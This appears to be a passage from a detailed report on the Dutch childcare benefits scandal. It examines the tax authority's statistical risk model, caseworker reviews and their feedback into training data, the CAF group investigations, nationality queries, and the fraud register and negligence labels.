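This figure is hard to reconcile with the one for nationality. If half of the selected group had such a new number and only 21% did not have Dutch nationality, at least 29% were Dutch citizens with a new number. Some may have come from the Caribbean parts of the kingdom, whose inhabitants are Dutch citizens but would usually get a number only when they moved to the Netherlands. They probably do not account for all of the 29%, and there may be a problem with the data. If the figures are right, the age of the number identified many newcomers whom the nationality indicator would have missed.

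The childcare model used this indicator in only 21 runs, so it can't explain the whole disparity. But it shows that deleting a sensitive item can have little effect. When two indicators overlap, a regression divides the weight between them, and if analysts remove one, the other can partly replace it. The low predictive value of nationality in 2018 may therefore mean that claimants without Dutch nationality no longer made more errors, as the ministry suggested, or that other indicators already captured much of the same difference.

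A separate rule applied to newcomers, whatever their score. The Ministerie van Financiën's impact assessment describes an "unknown applicant" as someone whose citizen service number was less than a year old, who had never received an award above zero and who had a new draft decision since the last run. Because people born in the Netherlands get this number as babies, nearly all of these applicants must have recently come from abroad. The office generally regarded them as high-risk. In principle, it held back their claims and invited them to a tax office to show documents such as a rental contract or an agreement with a childcare provider.

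### How many people it affected

From 2014 to 2019, caseworkers carried out about 92,000 reviews of claims that the model had selected. About 66,000 concerned rent benefit and 26,000 childcare benefit. The reviews involved roughly 79,000 people, some of whom were reviewed more than once. The ministry found no usable data for 2013.

These totals are much higher than Koemans's recollection suggests. He told the Tweede Kamer that the list usually contained 100 to 150 cases per benefit per month, and sometimes perhaps 300. The ministry's totals for January 2014 to November 2019 average about 370 reviews a month for childcare and 930 for rent.

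The ministry's figures are better evidence for the whole period, because they come from work orders in the office's system rather than from memory. But Koemans may be right about the time he knew best, up to the summer of 2014, when the intensive supervision teams were still new. The list would have been longer if there had been more caseworkers.

The model selected only a small share of childcare claimants for review. Some 520,000 people received the benefit in an average year, and 26,000 reviews over six years amount to fewer than one a year per hundred recipients. There are roughly 44,000 recognised victims, so even if every review had led to a wrongful reclaim, which is very unlikely, other routes would have to account for many of them. The comparison is rough because it leaves out 2013 and any harm that followed when the office passed risk scores to other teams.

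### Switched off twice

The office stopped selecting claims with the model in November 2019 because it needed its caseworkers to deal with the objections and complaints that were piling up, not because it had found a fault in the model. The management team shut the model down for good in July 2020 because it did not comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The office had not properly described the privacy risks, or what it would do about them, in an impact assessment. The GDPR had applied since May 2018, so the office had used the model to select claims for about eighteen months without an adequate assessment.

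Management adopted the assessment in March 2021, eight months after the final shutdown. In the meantime, the office had begun to design a successor. It decided not to reuse the old training examples and dropped variable weights. Under the new method, a claim could qualify for review if it met a single indicator, such as three changes of rent in quick succession. Both the caseworker and the claimant would learn the reason. In September 2021 the office decided to try the method on 500 rent benefit claims.

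The Ministerie van Financiën's *Gegevensbeschermingseffectbeoordeling* classifies the old model as profiling, the automated evaluation of people based on their personal characteristics. The GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have serious consequences for people. The ministry reasoned that this restriction did not apply because a caseworker examined every claim the model selected. It called this "semi-automated" decision-making and treated the caseworker as a safeguard, expecting them to assess any unjustified distinction the model had made and correct it if necessary.

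Caseworkers saw one claim at a time. By the time a caseworker opened a file, the benefits office had already withheld payment because of the claimant's risk score. The caseworker could approve the claim and end the delay, but could not tell from a single file that people without Dutch nationality were six times as likely as Dutch nationals to be selected for review.

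## What caseworkers checked after the model selected a claim

Suppose Maria, the Portuguese mother from the invented example, applies for childcare benefit for the first time in March 2016, and the risk model ranks her claim just above that month's cutoff. The office postpones its formal decision, so her first €1,260 doesn't arrive. Her claim goes to a caseworker in a batch. The caseworker can look up her income, her two children, the hours of care and the name of the nursery. But the caseworker doesn't learn that she scored 0.79, or that with a Dutch passport she would have scored 0.69 and received her money on time.

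The caseworker had to check whether the claim met the conditions of the law. In its letter of December 2021, the Ministerie van Financiën mentioned the parent's working hours, her own contribution and whether the provider was on the official register. To test these, the caseworker asked the parent for evidence and decided whether to request a few documents or full proof covering a longer period. The parent could probably find one month's payslip in a few minutes, but a year of invoices, contracts and bank statements could easily have a gap, and under the all-or-nothing rule she could lose the whole award because of it.

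Caseworkers did the whole review at their desks. According to the 2017 evaluation by the Belastingdienst, the Benefits office did no physical inspections itself and worked with another branch of the tax authority if a case needed one. Nobody would normally have gone to the nursery to check whether Maria's children were there.

If Maria sent everything and it matched her claim, the caseworker released the payment, which the review had delayed by a month or more. If her bank statements showed that she had not paid a small part of her own contribution, the caseworker treated the whole claim as unjustified. The Ministerie van Financiën also conceded that the office wrongly corrected awards when documents did not arrive or when its own staff failed to record them properly, which meant a mother could lose her benefit over papers she had sent.

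The office later counted how these reviews had ended, in *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, which it published in January 2024. The figures cover every review of a claim selected by the model from 2014 to 2019:

| Award after the review | Childcare | Rent |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | 1,813 (7%) | 4,115 (6%) |
| Unchanged | 7,866 (30%) | 17,380 (26%) |
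| Reduced | 6,155 (24%) | 19,186 (29%) |
| Stopped | 10,181 (39%) | 26,069 (39%) |

Caseworkers cut or stopped 63% of the childcare claims and 68% of the rent claims. According to the 2017 evaluation, 70% to 90% needed correcting. These figures may be compatible, since an increase is also a correction. Including increases, caseworkers changed 70% of the childcare claims and 74% of the rent claims.

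Of the childcare claims that caseworkers cut or stopped, 55% were reduced by more than €5,000 for the year and 29% by more than €10,000. These reductions in the yearly award include money that the office had not yet paid out, so they can't be treated as debts. In 5,742 of the childcare cases, the award for the year before or the year after also changed.

### Letters, reminders and stopped payments

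Caseworkers stopped 39% of the claims, but most of the parents affected lost their benefit without a caseworker ever seeing a complete set of documents. The 39% figure therefore does not show that the model had found many parents with no right to childcare benefit.

The law required the office to first ask for the missing information by letter. If the parent did not reply, or replied incompletely, the office had to send a reminder with a new deadline, and it could stop the benefit only after that deadline had passed. In some of its work, however, the office used a combined letter, the *stop-rappelbrief*, which reminded the parent and stopped the benefit at the same time. The office, which no longer uses this letter, acknowledged the practice in December 2024 in its study of caseworkers' files, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*.

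Caseworkers often sent no reminder before stopping a benefit. According to the January 2024 data analysis, they requested documents in 18,306 childcare reviews and received none in 7,946 (43%). In 6,699 cases, two-thirds of all the childcare claims they stopped, they had sent a request but no reminder.

These totals do not show whether the parents had failed to reply or had sent documents that proved them ineligible. The file study included 100 childcare claims that caseworkers had stopped after the model selected them. In 92 of them, the caseworker had asked for documents. Two parents sent everything, and 88 sent nothing or not enough. Caseworkers reminded six of the 88.

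Failure to reply is some evidence against a claim, because someone who has invented a child has no nursery contract to send. But a parent may also have moved house, misunderstood the letter, sent eleven bank statements instead of twelve, or panicked. A reminder is a simple way to find out which parents still have documents to send. The office sent no reminder in most of these cases, so it could not know how many of the parents it cut off were entitled to the money.

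Some parents whose childcare claims the office stopped were evidently entitled to the benefit, at least for part of the year. The office stopped 10,181 claims, but only 7,222 of all the childcare cases ended without a final award above zero, so at least 2,959 of the stopped claims must have ended with one. Some parents may have been entitled only for the months before the office stopped paying, and others may have found their documents later or won an objection. On average, the final award was €1,021 higher than the amount the caseworker had left in place, and it came 530 days after the review.

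### Reviewing without the score

The office did not tell caseworkers a claim's risk score or why the model had selected it. There is a good argument for withholding both. People tend to defer to a machine's number, and a caseworker who saw a score of 0.95 might look harder for an error or read an unclear bank statement in the least favourable way. Doctors sometimes give a second opinion without seeing the first for the same reason. Withholding the reason for selection also kept the nationality indicator from the person who decided on the claim. The office's researchers found no reference to nationality or criminal records in any of the 2,400 files they examined.

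But the blinding was only partial. The intensive supervision teams got most of their work from the top of the model's ranking, in batches that the office had classified as high-risk. Caseworkers on these teams could not distinguish a claim that had scored 0.76 from one that had scored 0.98, but they could infer that the office distrusted both and defer to its decision to select them.

Blinding also had a serious drawback, because caseworkers could not tell when the model had selected someone for a bad reason. In the invented example, Maria's score came from a low income, no partner, a small own contribution, many hours of care and no Dutch nationality, none of which is an error. A caseworker who saw this list might have checked one or two points and released the payment. After seeing the same list twenty times, the caseworker might have told the analysts that they kept sending single mothers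 who worked nearly full-time and had made no mistakes. Staff had discovered the shared-custody problem in an earlier check this way, because they knew what that check was meant to find. Without the list, the caseworker would mark Maria's claim as correct without learning why the model had selected it.

The office could have got most of the benefit of both approaches by having the caseworker decide on the claim first and see the reasons for its selection afterwards, with a form for reporting selections that made no sense. Giving the reason from the start, as the office planned for the model's successor, works better with a single indicator, because it points to a possible mistake that the caseworker can ask about. The old model combined indicators, and it isn't obvious what a caseworker should ask a parent whose claim was selected because she has a low income and lives 11 km from the nursery.

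Caseworkers and their team leaders told evaluators from the Belastingdienst that they often did not know why they had been given a particular batch. Nobody reported the results back to them, so they could not tell whether they were asking for the right documents or whether their approach worked. They had no direct contact with the team responsible for the model. Questions had to go through a separate quality team and passed through so many people that some employees looked for answers elsewhere or did not ask. The staff who dealt with phone calls, complaints and objections heard most about what went wrong, but had no organised way to pass it on.

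Changes to the caseworkers' instructions did not always reach them. In February 2017 the office published new instructions on its intranet, reversing its 2015 order to look only at the flagged benefit. When the evaluators visited later that year, neither the caseworkers nor their managers knew about the change, and most still worked from the old version.

To check the caseworkers' work, someone in each team reassessed a percentage of the finished files, and the quality team took its own samples. The results got substantially worse when the office gave teams work they were not equipped for, so these checks could detect careless reviews. They presumably could not detect a harsh rule that a caseworker had applied correctly, or a claim the office should never have selected.

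### The file study of December 2024

In the file study, the Benefits office examined whether caseworkers had treated people selected by the model more harshly than people selected in other ways. Employees who knew the work but had never handled claims selected by the model went through 2,400 files. They recorded every step their colleagues had taken, from the first contact to any objection or appeal, and were told not to judge those steps.

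Two outside professors, Rick van Baaren (social and cultural psychology) and Peter van der Heijden (statistics for the social sciences), supervised the study from January 2024. They were independent of the office but not of the study, because they chaired the meetings, helped design the study and endorsed the report.

Half of the files came from the model, 600 for each benefit. The researchers drew 100 from each of these groups:

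- claims that caseworkers had stopped;
- claims they had cut by at least the average percentage (45% for childcare and 42.5% for rent);
- claims they had cut by less than that;
- claims they had left unchanged;
- claims they had raised;
- claims by people whom the government later recognised as victims.

The other 1,200 files, divided in the same way, came from checks that did not use the model. The childcare files came from a procedure called "high benefit, high risk", which selected awards above a certain yearly amount. The rent files were claims by people a caseworker had earlier marked for extra checks. The rent comparison was almost useless, since caseworkers had requested documents in only 12 of those 600 files, probably because they had recently checked the same people and still had the papers.

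These are the main results for childcare:

| | Selected by the model | High-benefit checks |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker requested documents | 448 of 600 (75%) | 499 of 600 (83%) |
| Parent did not reply fully | 221 of 448 (49%) | 197 of 499 (39%) |
| Caseworker then sent a reminder | 71 of 221 (32%) | 14 of 197 (7%) |
| Caseworker phoned the parent or a third party | 96 of 600 (16%) | 77 of 600 (13%) |
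| Objection or request for revision succeeded | 46 of 67 (69%) | 51 of 81 (63%) |
| Caseworker flagged the parent for separate handling | 233 of 600 (39%) | 186 of 600 (31%) |

On several of these points, the parents selected by the model fared better. Caseworkers reminded them more than four times as often and phoned them slightly more often, but still did not remind two-thirds of those who had failed to reply fully. Few parents in either group were entered in the FSV fraud register through the Benefits office within a year (17 and 24), and caseworkers passed only six of the 2,400 files to a fraud team.

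The clearest disadvantage was the flag for separate handling (*afwijkend behandelen*), which sent every new claim or change by a flagged person straight to manual review, regardless of the model's result. The flag was meant partly to stop people from undoing the result of a review by re-entering the old data. The office's instructions did not make clear when to use it, so caseworkers decided for themselves. Among the childcare claims they had stopped, they flagged 91 of 100 selected by the model and 51 of 100 from the high-benefit checks.

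A single high score could therefore affect a parent long after the month the model selected her. If Maria missed the letter and lost her benefit, the flag would send her next application back to a caseworker even if her score had dropped. The follow-up was usually light, though, and caseworkers asked for new evidence in only 7 of the 233 flagged cases. The office has since deleted all flags more than a year old and tightened the rules for using flags.

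Van Baaren and Van der Heijden found no indication that manual reviews of claims selected by the model were harsher than other manual reviews. This seems a fair reading of the files, but it only compares the reviews with each other. In the high-benefit checks, caseworkers applied the same all-or-nothing rule and also usually failed to send reminders, so a parent whom the model had not selected could also lose €10,000 over a missing bank statement. The researchers acknowledged in an appendix that the approach may have been needlessly harsh in all the groups, and they advised the office to study what makes a review harsh. They listed the proportion of incorrect claims a caseworker sees as one possible cause, which is a real concern for teams that worked mainly on high-risk batches.

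The study also could not compare how often caseworkers stopped claims from the model and from the high-benefit checks, which was one of the most important comparisons. The researchers took 100 stopped claims from each group, so they could compare only how caseworkers had reached the decision to stop them. Even if caseworkers had stopped claims from the model twice as often, each sample would still have contained 100 claims.

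The study also does not show whether the decisions were right. The researchers deliberately did not reassess any claims, because the rules and the available information might have changed since. The only hint comes from the 67 of the 600 files from the model in which parents objected or asked for a revision. The office reversed its decision in 46 of them (69%). That rate is high, but parents with a strong case are more likely to object, and some probably won by sending documents that had been missing. It therefore does not show that 69% of all the decisions were mistaken, or that the parents who did not object had no case.

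The sample's group sizes are useful for comparison but don't match the real proportions, so the counts are not estimates for all selected claims. Stopped claims make up a sixth of the sample but 39% of the real total, and caseworkers flagged the parents with these claims most often. Weighting the groups by their actual size raises the share of parents flagged for separate handling from 39% to between 43% and 50%. Even this range is rough, since the sample may not reflect how the reviews were spread over the years.

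The study also left out fines and the label "intent or gross negligence" because caseworkers' files lacked the necessary data. It could not measure how a review affected someone's private life.

Leaving aside the group that consisted entirely of recognised victims, of the 500 childcare claimants selected by the model, the government had recognised 146 as victims, compared with 145 of the 500 selected by the high-benefit checks. Once caseworkers had reached the same kind of decision, how the parent had been selected seems to have made no difference to whether they were harmed.

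In the data analysis, 4,451 of the 20,022 people whose childcare claims the model had selected were recognised victims. That is more than a fifth of those selected, but only about a tenth of the 43,753 victims whom the government had recognised by the end of 2025. The true share of victims whom the model had selected is probably somewhat higher, because the analysis is almost two years older than that total and leaves out 2013. The model's selection may not have been the cause of their harm, since the same parent could have come under suspicion in another way.

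### From decisions to training examples

A caseworker's decision also became a training example for the model. Koemans, the Deloitte manager, told the Tweede Kamer that this happened only after a thorough assessment, in which the caseworker had contacted the claimant and looked at the evidence. He had not checked how caseworkers followed up the list, and said that doing so was not part of his job.

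In the 43% of requests that brought in no documents, the caseworker had no new evidence. If the caseworker stopped the benefit and the analysts then used the decision, a claim that nobody had been able to assess became an example of an incorrect claim. Koemans did not describe any step that would have removed such cases.

In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 parents, A and B, each have errors in 20% of their claims. But parents in group B have more trouble with official letters, perhaps because they have recently moved to the country, and 40% of them fail to send all the documents, compared with 10% in group A. Parents who fail to send them are no more likely than the others to have made a mistake, but caseworkers stop all of their benefits. Among parents who send everything, caseworkers find every error and make none of their own.

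| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Claims that contain an error | 200 | 200 |
| Parents who do not reply fully | 100 | 400 |
| Errors found among those who reply | 180 | 120 |
| Claims recorded as incorrect | 280 (28%) | 520 (52%) |

According to the records, group B is nearly twice as likely to make mistakes. A logistic regression trained on these records will give a positive weight to anything that distinguishes group B from group A, such as a recently issued citizen service number. The office selects claims from the top of the ranking, so group B may soon fill the whole list.

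Suppose that caseworkers then review 500 claims, all from group B. They will record 260 of them (52%) as incorrect. If they had drawn 500 claims at random from both groups, they would have recorded about 200 (40%) as incorrect. Each list would contain about 100 claims with an error, and the model would have selected only for parents who were less likely to answer letters. A manager who compared the 52% with the 40% would wrongly conclude that the model was clearly better than chance.

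The difference between the groups can cause harm even if it doesn't grow each month, as long as every new round of reviews seems to confirm it. Nobody would find the mistake by looking at the results, because the same mistake affects them.

Whether this happened in practice is uncertain, because the office has not published how often different groups of claimants replied to its letters. But the office explained the nationality indicator by saying that claimants without Dutch nationality had more difficulty with their claims, so they quite likely replied less often too.

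Other sources of training examples had a similar weakness. The Ministerie van Financiën wrote that the office also trained the model on its decisions about people on a watch list, and that it manually reviewed every claim or change these people made. The fraud team had added them to the list by hand. The team's suspicion led to more reviews under a strict rule, and so to more examples marked as incorrect.

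The office evaluated how the model worked technically, how claims were handled and the financial yield, but the Ministerie van Financiën conceded that it had not thought enough about the people the model selected. It began to examine this in 2018 but did so seriously only at the end of 2019, when it was about to stop using the model. At Koemans's hearing, Senna Maatoug, a member of the inquiry, said that according to the committee's information the model kept fishing "in the same corner of the pond". Koemans could not explain why. He thought the office's data would answer the question very well, but he did not have them.

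### What the 90% to 95% measured

Each month, before anyone contacted the claimants, staff checked a sample of the claims the model had selected and confirmed 90% to 95% of them as high-risk. According to the Belastingdienst's 2017 evaluation, the sample was 100 claims, and members of the intensive supervision teams assessed it. Those teams then received most of the high-risk claims for review, and their decisions helped to train the next version of the model.

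Koemans treated the percentage as a measure of quality. He told the Tweede Kamer that the statistical tests and this percentage were the two ways to establish whether the indicators were reliable. He also called it the most important criterion for judging whether the training examples were good enough. When Maatoug asked whether a new indicator had ever made the model much better, Koemans answered that a huge leap was no longer really possible because the percentage was already so high.

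But a claim that looks risky can be correct. From 2014 to 2019, 37% of the selected childcare claims were left unchanged or raised after a full review, even though caseworkers applied the law strictly and stopped the benefits of many parents who had not replied. Koemans's figure dates from the early years, so the periods differ, but the gap between the two figures is large enough to suggest that staff were poor at telling from the data alone which claims contained an error, or were simply agreeing with a list they knew to be high-risk.

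With little extra work, the office could have mixed 50 selected claims with 50 that the model had ranked low and asked staff to assess all 100 without knowing which group each came from. If staff had called 90% of the selected claims and 10% of the others high-risk, the model would at least have matched their judgement. But if they had called 90% of both groups high-risk, the percentage for selected claims would have been no evidence that the model worked. Because staff assessed only selected claims, the office could not tell which of these was the case.

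### Did the office use random samples?

When a model learns mainly from its own selections, the usual remedy is to have caseworkers also review claims drawn at random. Analysts can then see how many errors there are among people the model would not have selected. The evidence conflicts on whether the office reviewed random samples.

Maatoug told Koemans that the committee had heard in the previous hearing that the office had used no random samples. She was probably referring to Veringmeier's testimony that morning. Koemans contradicted this under oath, saying that he had pointed out that random samples were necessary, that his team had supplied lists of randomly drawn claims, and that some of these had come back as training examples. There was no report on them.

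The documents partly support Koemans. The Ministerie van Financiën told parliament that over the years the office had also assessed claims drawn at random. A December 2013 plan, which the Belastingdienst quotes in its evaluation, told the intensive supervision teams to check samples of claims that the model had ranked as moderate or low risk. But this task is missing from the evaluation's list of the work those teams were actually doing by 2017, though another team had taken over some work on low-risk claims.

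The witnesses may have been thinking of different periods. Veringmeier organised the launch weekend, when there was no time for a random sample, and Koemans arrived about six weeks later. The office most likely reviewed some random claims, but too few or too irregularly for anyone to remember them as part of the routine.

More random samples would have solved only half of the problem. In the invented example, a random sample would include enough parents from group A, but parents in group B would still fail to return their documents four times as often, and the records would again show error rates of 28% and 52%. To correct this, analysts would have had to treat an unanswered letter as missing information instead of an error, or caseworkers would have had to find out why the parent had not replied. Caseworkers had phoned the parent or someone else involved in 96 of the 600 childcare files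 selected by the model.

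## Group investigations, blacklists and the label of deliberate fault

A parent could also lose her benefit because officials distrusted the agency that had found her childminder. In August 2013, four months after the news of the Bulgarian fraud, the tax authority set up the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF) to catch people who organised fraud for others. The team dealt with both taxes and benefits and started with old tips that nobody had followed up. By late 2019 there had been 170 CAF cases involving benefits, according to *Omzien in verwondering* (2019), the interim report of the Adviescommissie uitvoering toeslagen, which advised the government on compensating parents.

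The best-known group investigation was CAF 11, code-named Hawaii, which concerned Dadim, a childminding agency in Eindhoven. Such agencies match parents with childminders, who look after a few children in a private home.

### How 302 parents came under suspicion

In April 2011 the municipal health service, which inspects childcare, sent the Benefits office its findings on Dadim's childminders in the Rotterdam area. Inspectors had visited 31 of the 35 they knew of there and judged 19 of them negatively. *Factsheets over CAF 11* (2019), a set of notes in which officials later reconstructed the case, includes the findings. Most concerned the quality of care. Some childminders spoke too little Dutch to hold a conversation, and many had a standard safety checklist that mentioned cellars and gardens their homes did not have. Only a few findings were relevant to benefits, such as that eight childminders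 had already stopped working and that some children were at a different address from the registered one.

An official submitted these findings as a tip in September 2013, more than two years later. The case description that followed, the Belastingdienst's *casus "Hawaii"* (2012), is dated October 2012. This must be a mistake, because the CAF team did not exist yet, and the factsheets date the description to October 2013. *Casus "Hawaii"* states that inspectors had visited nearly all of the agency's childminders in early 2013. The inspection took place two years earlier, and the 31 childminders visited were about a fifth of the 157 that the same document attributes to Dadim.

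More recent and more favourable information about Dadim existed. Inspectors had asked for action on seven shortcomings at the agency in 2011 and on two in 2012. In 2013 they asked for none and complimented the owner. The tax authority had also audited Dadim's books for 2005 to 2011 and concluded in January 2013 that the agency had to repay €1,976. The officials who reviewed the CAF file in 2019 found neither the public inspection reports in it nor any sign that the audit had influenced the investigation. However, an inspector in Eindhoven had noted in the *Inspectierapport gastouderbureau* (May 2011) that Dadim's files did not contain a contract for every parent, the kind of document the Benefits office later asked parents to provide.

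Dadim also came under suspicion because of its links to two other agencies. In 2012 one of them had referred clients to Dadim on its website, and the fiscal investigation service had investigated that agency for fraud. When the CAF team took up the case, that investigation had been over for two years and the agency's owners had settled. The CAF team leader later said his team had known nothing about the investigation's progress and had not needed to know. In early 2014 Dadim took over the other agency, about which the health service had sent several tips.

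Officials visited 16 childminders in November 2013. In May 2014 they looked at the files of eight parents at the agency (the committee put the number at about ten). *Casus Hawaii*, an internal note for the staff who handled objections, lists what they found. Some parents and childminders looked after each other's children, and the childminder was often a relative. Most of the timesheets showed the same hours all year, even on public holidays. That is a good reason to check how many hours of care a family really used, but it does not prove there was no care, and it is not evidence about the parents whose files nobody had opened.

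The group of suspects nevertheless grew to 302 parents. Officials searched the databases for everyone who had used a Dadim childminder between 2012 and 2014 and found 274 parents, 99 of whom had been clients of an agency that Dadim had just taken over. Another five had used one of the other two agencies and apparently never moved to Dadim. The last 23 were included because their childcare was at the address of Dadim's office, where the owner also ran a nursery. These last two groups, nearly one in ten of the suspects, had no known link to a Dadim childminder.

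### Stop first, ask later

The case description had proposed first checking whether children were really being looked after, then stopping the payments, and then checking the records. In April 2014 the CAF team asked for the benefits to be stopped, but the office did not yet do so. In June the case went to one of the intensive supervision teams. The office's representative on the CAF team told the supervision team to stop the payments for 2014 and check the parents' claims for 2012 to 2014.

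That summer the office summoned 201 parents to a counter with their evidence and asked another 87 to send it by post. It sent the remaining 14 neither letter. Of the 302 parents, 235 were then receiving childcare benefit, and the office stopped it before assessing their evidence. Other counts differ slightly. *Geen powerplay maar fairplay*, the National Ombudsman's 2017 report on the case, mentions about 232 families. An internal evaluation cited in parliamentary questions (Tweede Kamer, 2019) gives 248 stopped awards among 317 people.

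Parents who did not reply or turn up lost the benefit definitively. Those who did send documents faced what the Adviescommissie uitvoering toeslagen called a "zero tolerance" check. Caseworkers looked for any shortcoming, however small, in the parents' records and payments, without making clear what was missing or giving parents a chance to correct it. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a shortcoming in one year could lose parents that whole year's benefit, and the office was checking three years at once. If Anna had used a Dadim childminder and had a small gap in her payments each year, she could have owed €45,360.

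In February 2015 officials concluded from the results of the investigation that there was no fraud case against the agency, but some of the parents were still in court in 2019.

According to the committee, the office had assumed from the start that these parents had committed fraud, solely because they were part of CAF 11. The assumption became part of the work instructions. Staff further down the line knew the instructions but not the reason for them, and in time they stopped distinguishing between honest and dishonest parents. Even if four in five of the group had been cheating, about 60 parents would have been innocent. An individual check could have identified them, but not if the caseworker took a missing invoice as confirmation of the fraud that everyone already assumed.

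The committee relied on the office's documents and on interviews, including with some of the parents, and did not go through the case files. Its findings are therefore a better source on how the office treated the group than on how many parents had claimed correctly. The committee did not assume that all of them had, and proposed denying compensation to those with serious irregularities.

In its final advice, *Omzien in verwondering 2*, the committee repeated that suddenly stopping payments, although against the law, had done less harm than the biased examination that followed. The office's own remedy, begun in 2016, was to suspend payments in CAF cases instead of stopping them outright, but parents whose payments were suspended could still face the same examination.

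In *Toeslaggerelateerde CAF-zaken*, the central government's auditors found 41 CAF cases besides CAF 11 in which the tax authority had stopped at least one person's benefits before examining that person. Including CAF 11, this happened to about 1,300 people. That is equivalent to 3% of the recognised victims, compared with about a tenth for people whom the risk model had selected. The 1,300 do not include parents whom the office investigated as part of a group without stopping their money first, so CAF's true share must be higher. Still, the early stops that made the scandal famous can explain only a small part of it.

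### Nationality in the queries

An employee of the Benefits office filled in a form to find the parents who belonged to a case, and colleagues elsewhere in the tax authority ran a database query and returned a spreadsheet. The search could start from childminders' registration numbers, a postcode, or an IP address that many applicants had used. From 2013 the form also included a request for each parent's first and second nationality and any date of immigration, along with details such as name, address and date of birth.

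The tax authority had told journalists that such a query was an automatic printout of all the relevant data in the population register. In June 2019 officials found that staff had in fact asked for these items specifically. They recorded the correction in *Stand van zaken lopende procedures rondom CAF 11* (2019), a later part of the factsheets.

The employee who ran the queries said the purpose was to see how homogeneous a group was. CAF staff believed that homogeneity could be a sign of fraud, partly because the Bulgarian fraud had centred on people of one nationality in one block of flats in Rotterdam. The officials who looked into this in 2019 found no objective evidence for the belief.

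Of the 302 parents in CAF 11, 173 had both Turkish and Dutch nationality, 26 had only Turkish and 57 only Dutch. Of the 16 childminders whom officials visited, 13 had both nationalities. Dadim translated training material into Turkish for its childminders, and an agency that does so will probably attract Turkish-speaking families too, whether or not anyone is cheating.

The officials concluded in 2019 that they could neither confirm nor rule out ethnic profiling. The investigation had started with the health service's tip, before anyone looked up the parents' nationality. The officials also counted in the office's favour that it had requested the same data in every such case and had stopped the benefit of all the parents in CAF 11 regardless of nationality. Neither point is very reassuring, because routinely asking for nationality could have influenced many decisions about which agencies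 to pursue, and equal treatment within the group does not show why officials pursued that group.

The queries may also have contributed to the common belief that the algorithm penalised dual nationality. People reading a spreadsheet could identify the 173 parents with both nationalities, whom the risk model could not have distinguished from other Dutch citizens.

In April 2018 a new employee questioned the use of nationality and said she would leave it out of the summaries her colleagues based their decisions on. But nobody changed the query form, and nationality still occasionally appeared in the summaries. The office's management stopped the requests on 7 June 2019, while the factsheets were being prepared.

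### The fraud register and the supervision list

A CAF investigation cast suspicion on a group, but the tax authority also recorded suspicions about individuals. In the Benefits office, tips about possible fraud went to a reporting point run by the fraud team, where an employee chose by hand which ones to enter in the FSV register. Some tips came from caseworkers who suspected during a review that a claimant had deliberately given false information. The Ministerie van Financiën told parliament that an entry was often the starting point for an assessment, so a name in the register did not mean that anyone had established fraud.

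For many people the more serious consequence was being put on the supervision list (*toezichtlijst*) of people whose every claim or change went to a caseworker. An employee who suspected abuse or improper use could fill in a form to have a claimant and her partner added. A second employee had to assess the request, and in June 2019 only four people were authorised to edit the list.

Although this safeguard was reasonable on paper, about half of the people the office had registered in the FSV were also on the supervision list, and the ministry could not explain why some were on it and others were not.

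People stayed on the list for a long time. In June 2019, management made it standard procedure to remove anyone who turned out to be entitled to the benefit, and set a five-year limit for those who still needed watching. Until then, a mother could apparently pass a review and still have her next change of hours held up for another review.

In extreme cases the office could also bar parents from its online portal. They could then no longer see their decisions or report changes there and had to call a separate telephone number, even though the system relied on parents to report changes promptly.

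The tax authority switched off the FSV register on 27 February 2020 because the register did not comply with data protection law. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority over it.

### Intent or gross negligence

A parent who owed money could pay it back in 24 monthly instalments under the standard plan. For Anna's €15,120 that would be €630 a month, well over a third of her income. She could instead ask for a personal plan based on what she could afford. But her request also prompted the tax authority to consider whether the debt resulted from intent or gross negligence on her part. If it found either, it could refuse the personal plan.

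The refusal could push a family below the subsistence minimum, because the tax authority then ignored what they could afford. It could collect the debt by force, and in some cases it refused to join a voluntary debt settlement, in which creditors agree to accept part of what they are owed. The label mainly hurt people who could not pay. Eva and Daan, who could manage €245 a month for two years, would not have needed to ask for a personal plan.

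The Ministerie van Financiën has acknowledged that staff often gave the label without sufficient grounds, or too quickly when the debt exceeded a certain amount. In some periods, a debt above a certain amount led directly to the label, according to a footnote in the office's file study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*. Nobody had to judge what the parent had intended during those periods.

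The all-or-nothing rule made this particularly unfair because it inflated Anna's debt fortyfold, and the tax authority could then treat the size of the debt as evidence of bad faith.

The January 2024 *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling* counts what happened to claimants at some point after a caseworker had reviewed a claim selected by the risk model:

| 2014–2019 | Childcare | Rent |
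|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 26,054 | 66,828 |
| Followed by an intent or gross negligence label | 3,085 (11.8%) | 612 (0.9%) |
| Followed by placement on the supervision list | 774 (3.0%) | 226 (0.3%) |
| Followed by a fine | 136 (0.5%) | 34 (0.1%) |
| Average change in the yearly award | −€4,488 | −€896 |

The label was thirteen times as common after childcare reviews as after rent reviews. A limit based on the size of the debt is a simpler explanation than greater dishonesty among parents. More than half of the cuts in childcare benefit exceeded €5,000, whereas only 2% of those in rent benefit exceeded €4,000. The file study also mentions the limit as a possible reason.

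The office applied the label of intent or gross negligence in 3,085 cases but imposed only 136 fines. If it had really believed the label was correct in all those cases, it would probably have imposed more. This also suggests that staff needed much less evidence to apply the label than to impose a fine, though the comparison is not conclusive because the two measures had different procedures.

These figures do not show that the model caused the labels. The same parent could have had another debt, and the data do not link a label to a particular reclaim. They also do not cover parents whom the model never selected. *Onderzoek gebruik risicoscores van het risicoclassificatiemodel* (2023), by the consultancy PwC, had earlier reported somewhat lower totals, 2,751 for childcare and 599 for rent. The reason for the difference is unclear, but the contrast between the two benefits is almost the same.

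From 2017 the fraud team also assessed intent and gross negligence for the debt collection department. Its staff sometimes decided that the person they were assessing also belonged in the FSV, the fraud register. A parent could therefore end up in the register after asking for a payment plan she could afford.

### How far the risk scores travelled

People opened all of these routes, but the model may still have played a part in them. In December 2021 the Ministerie van Financiën told parliament that CAF investigations had not used the model. It corrected this in April 2022, after questions from journalists. The office's screening team, which assessed tips about organised abuse and helped decide whether to start a CAF investigation, had added risk scores to its assessments. It could then pass the scores on to the investigators.

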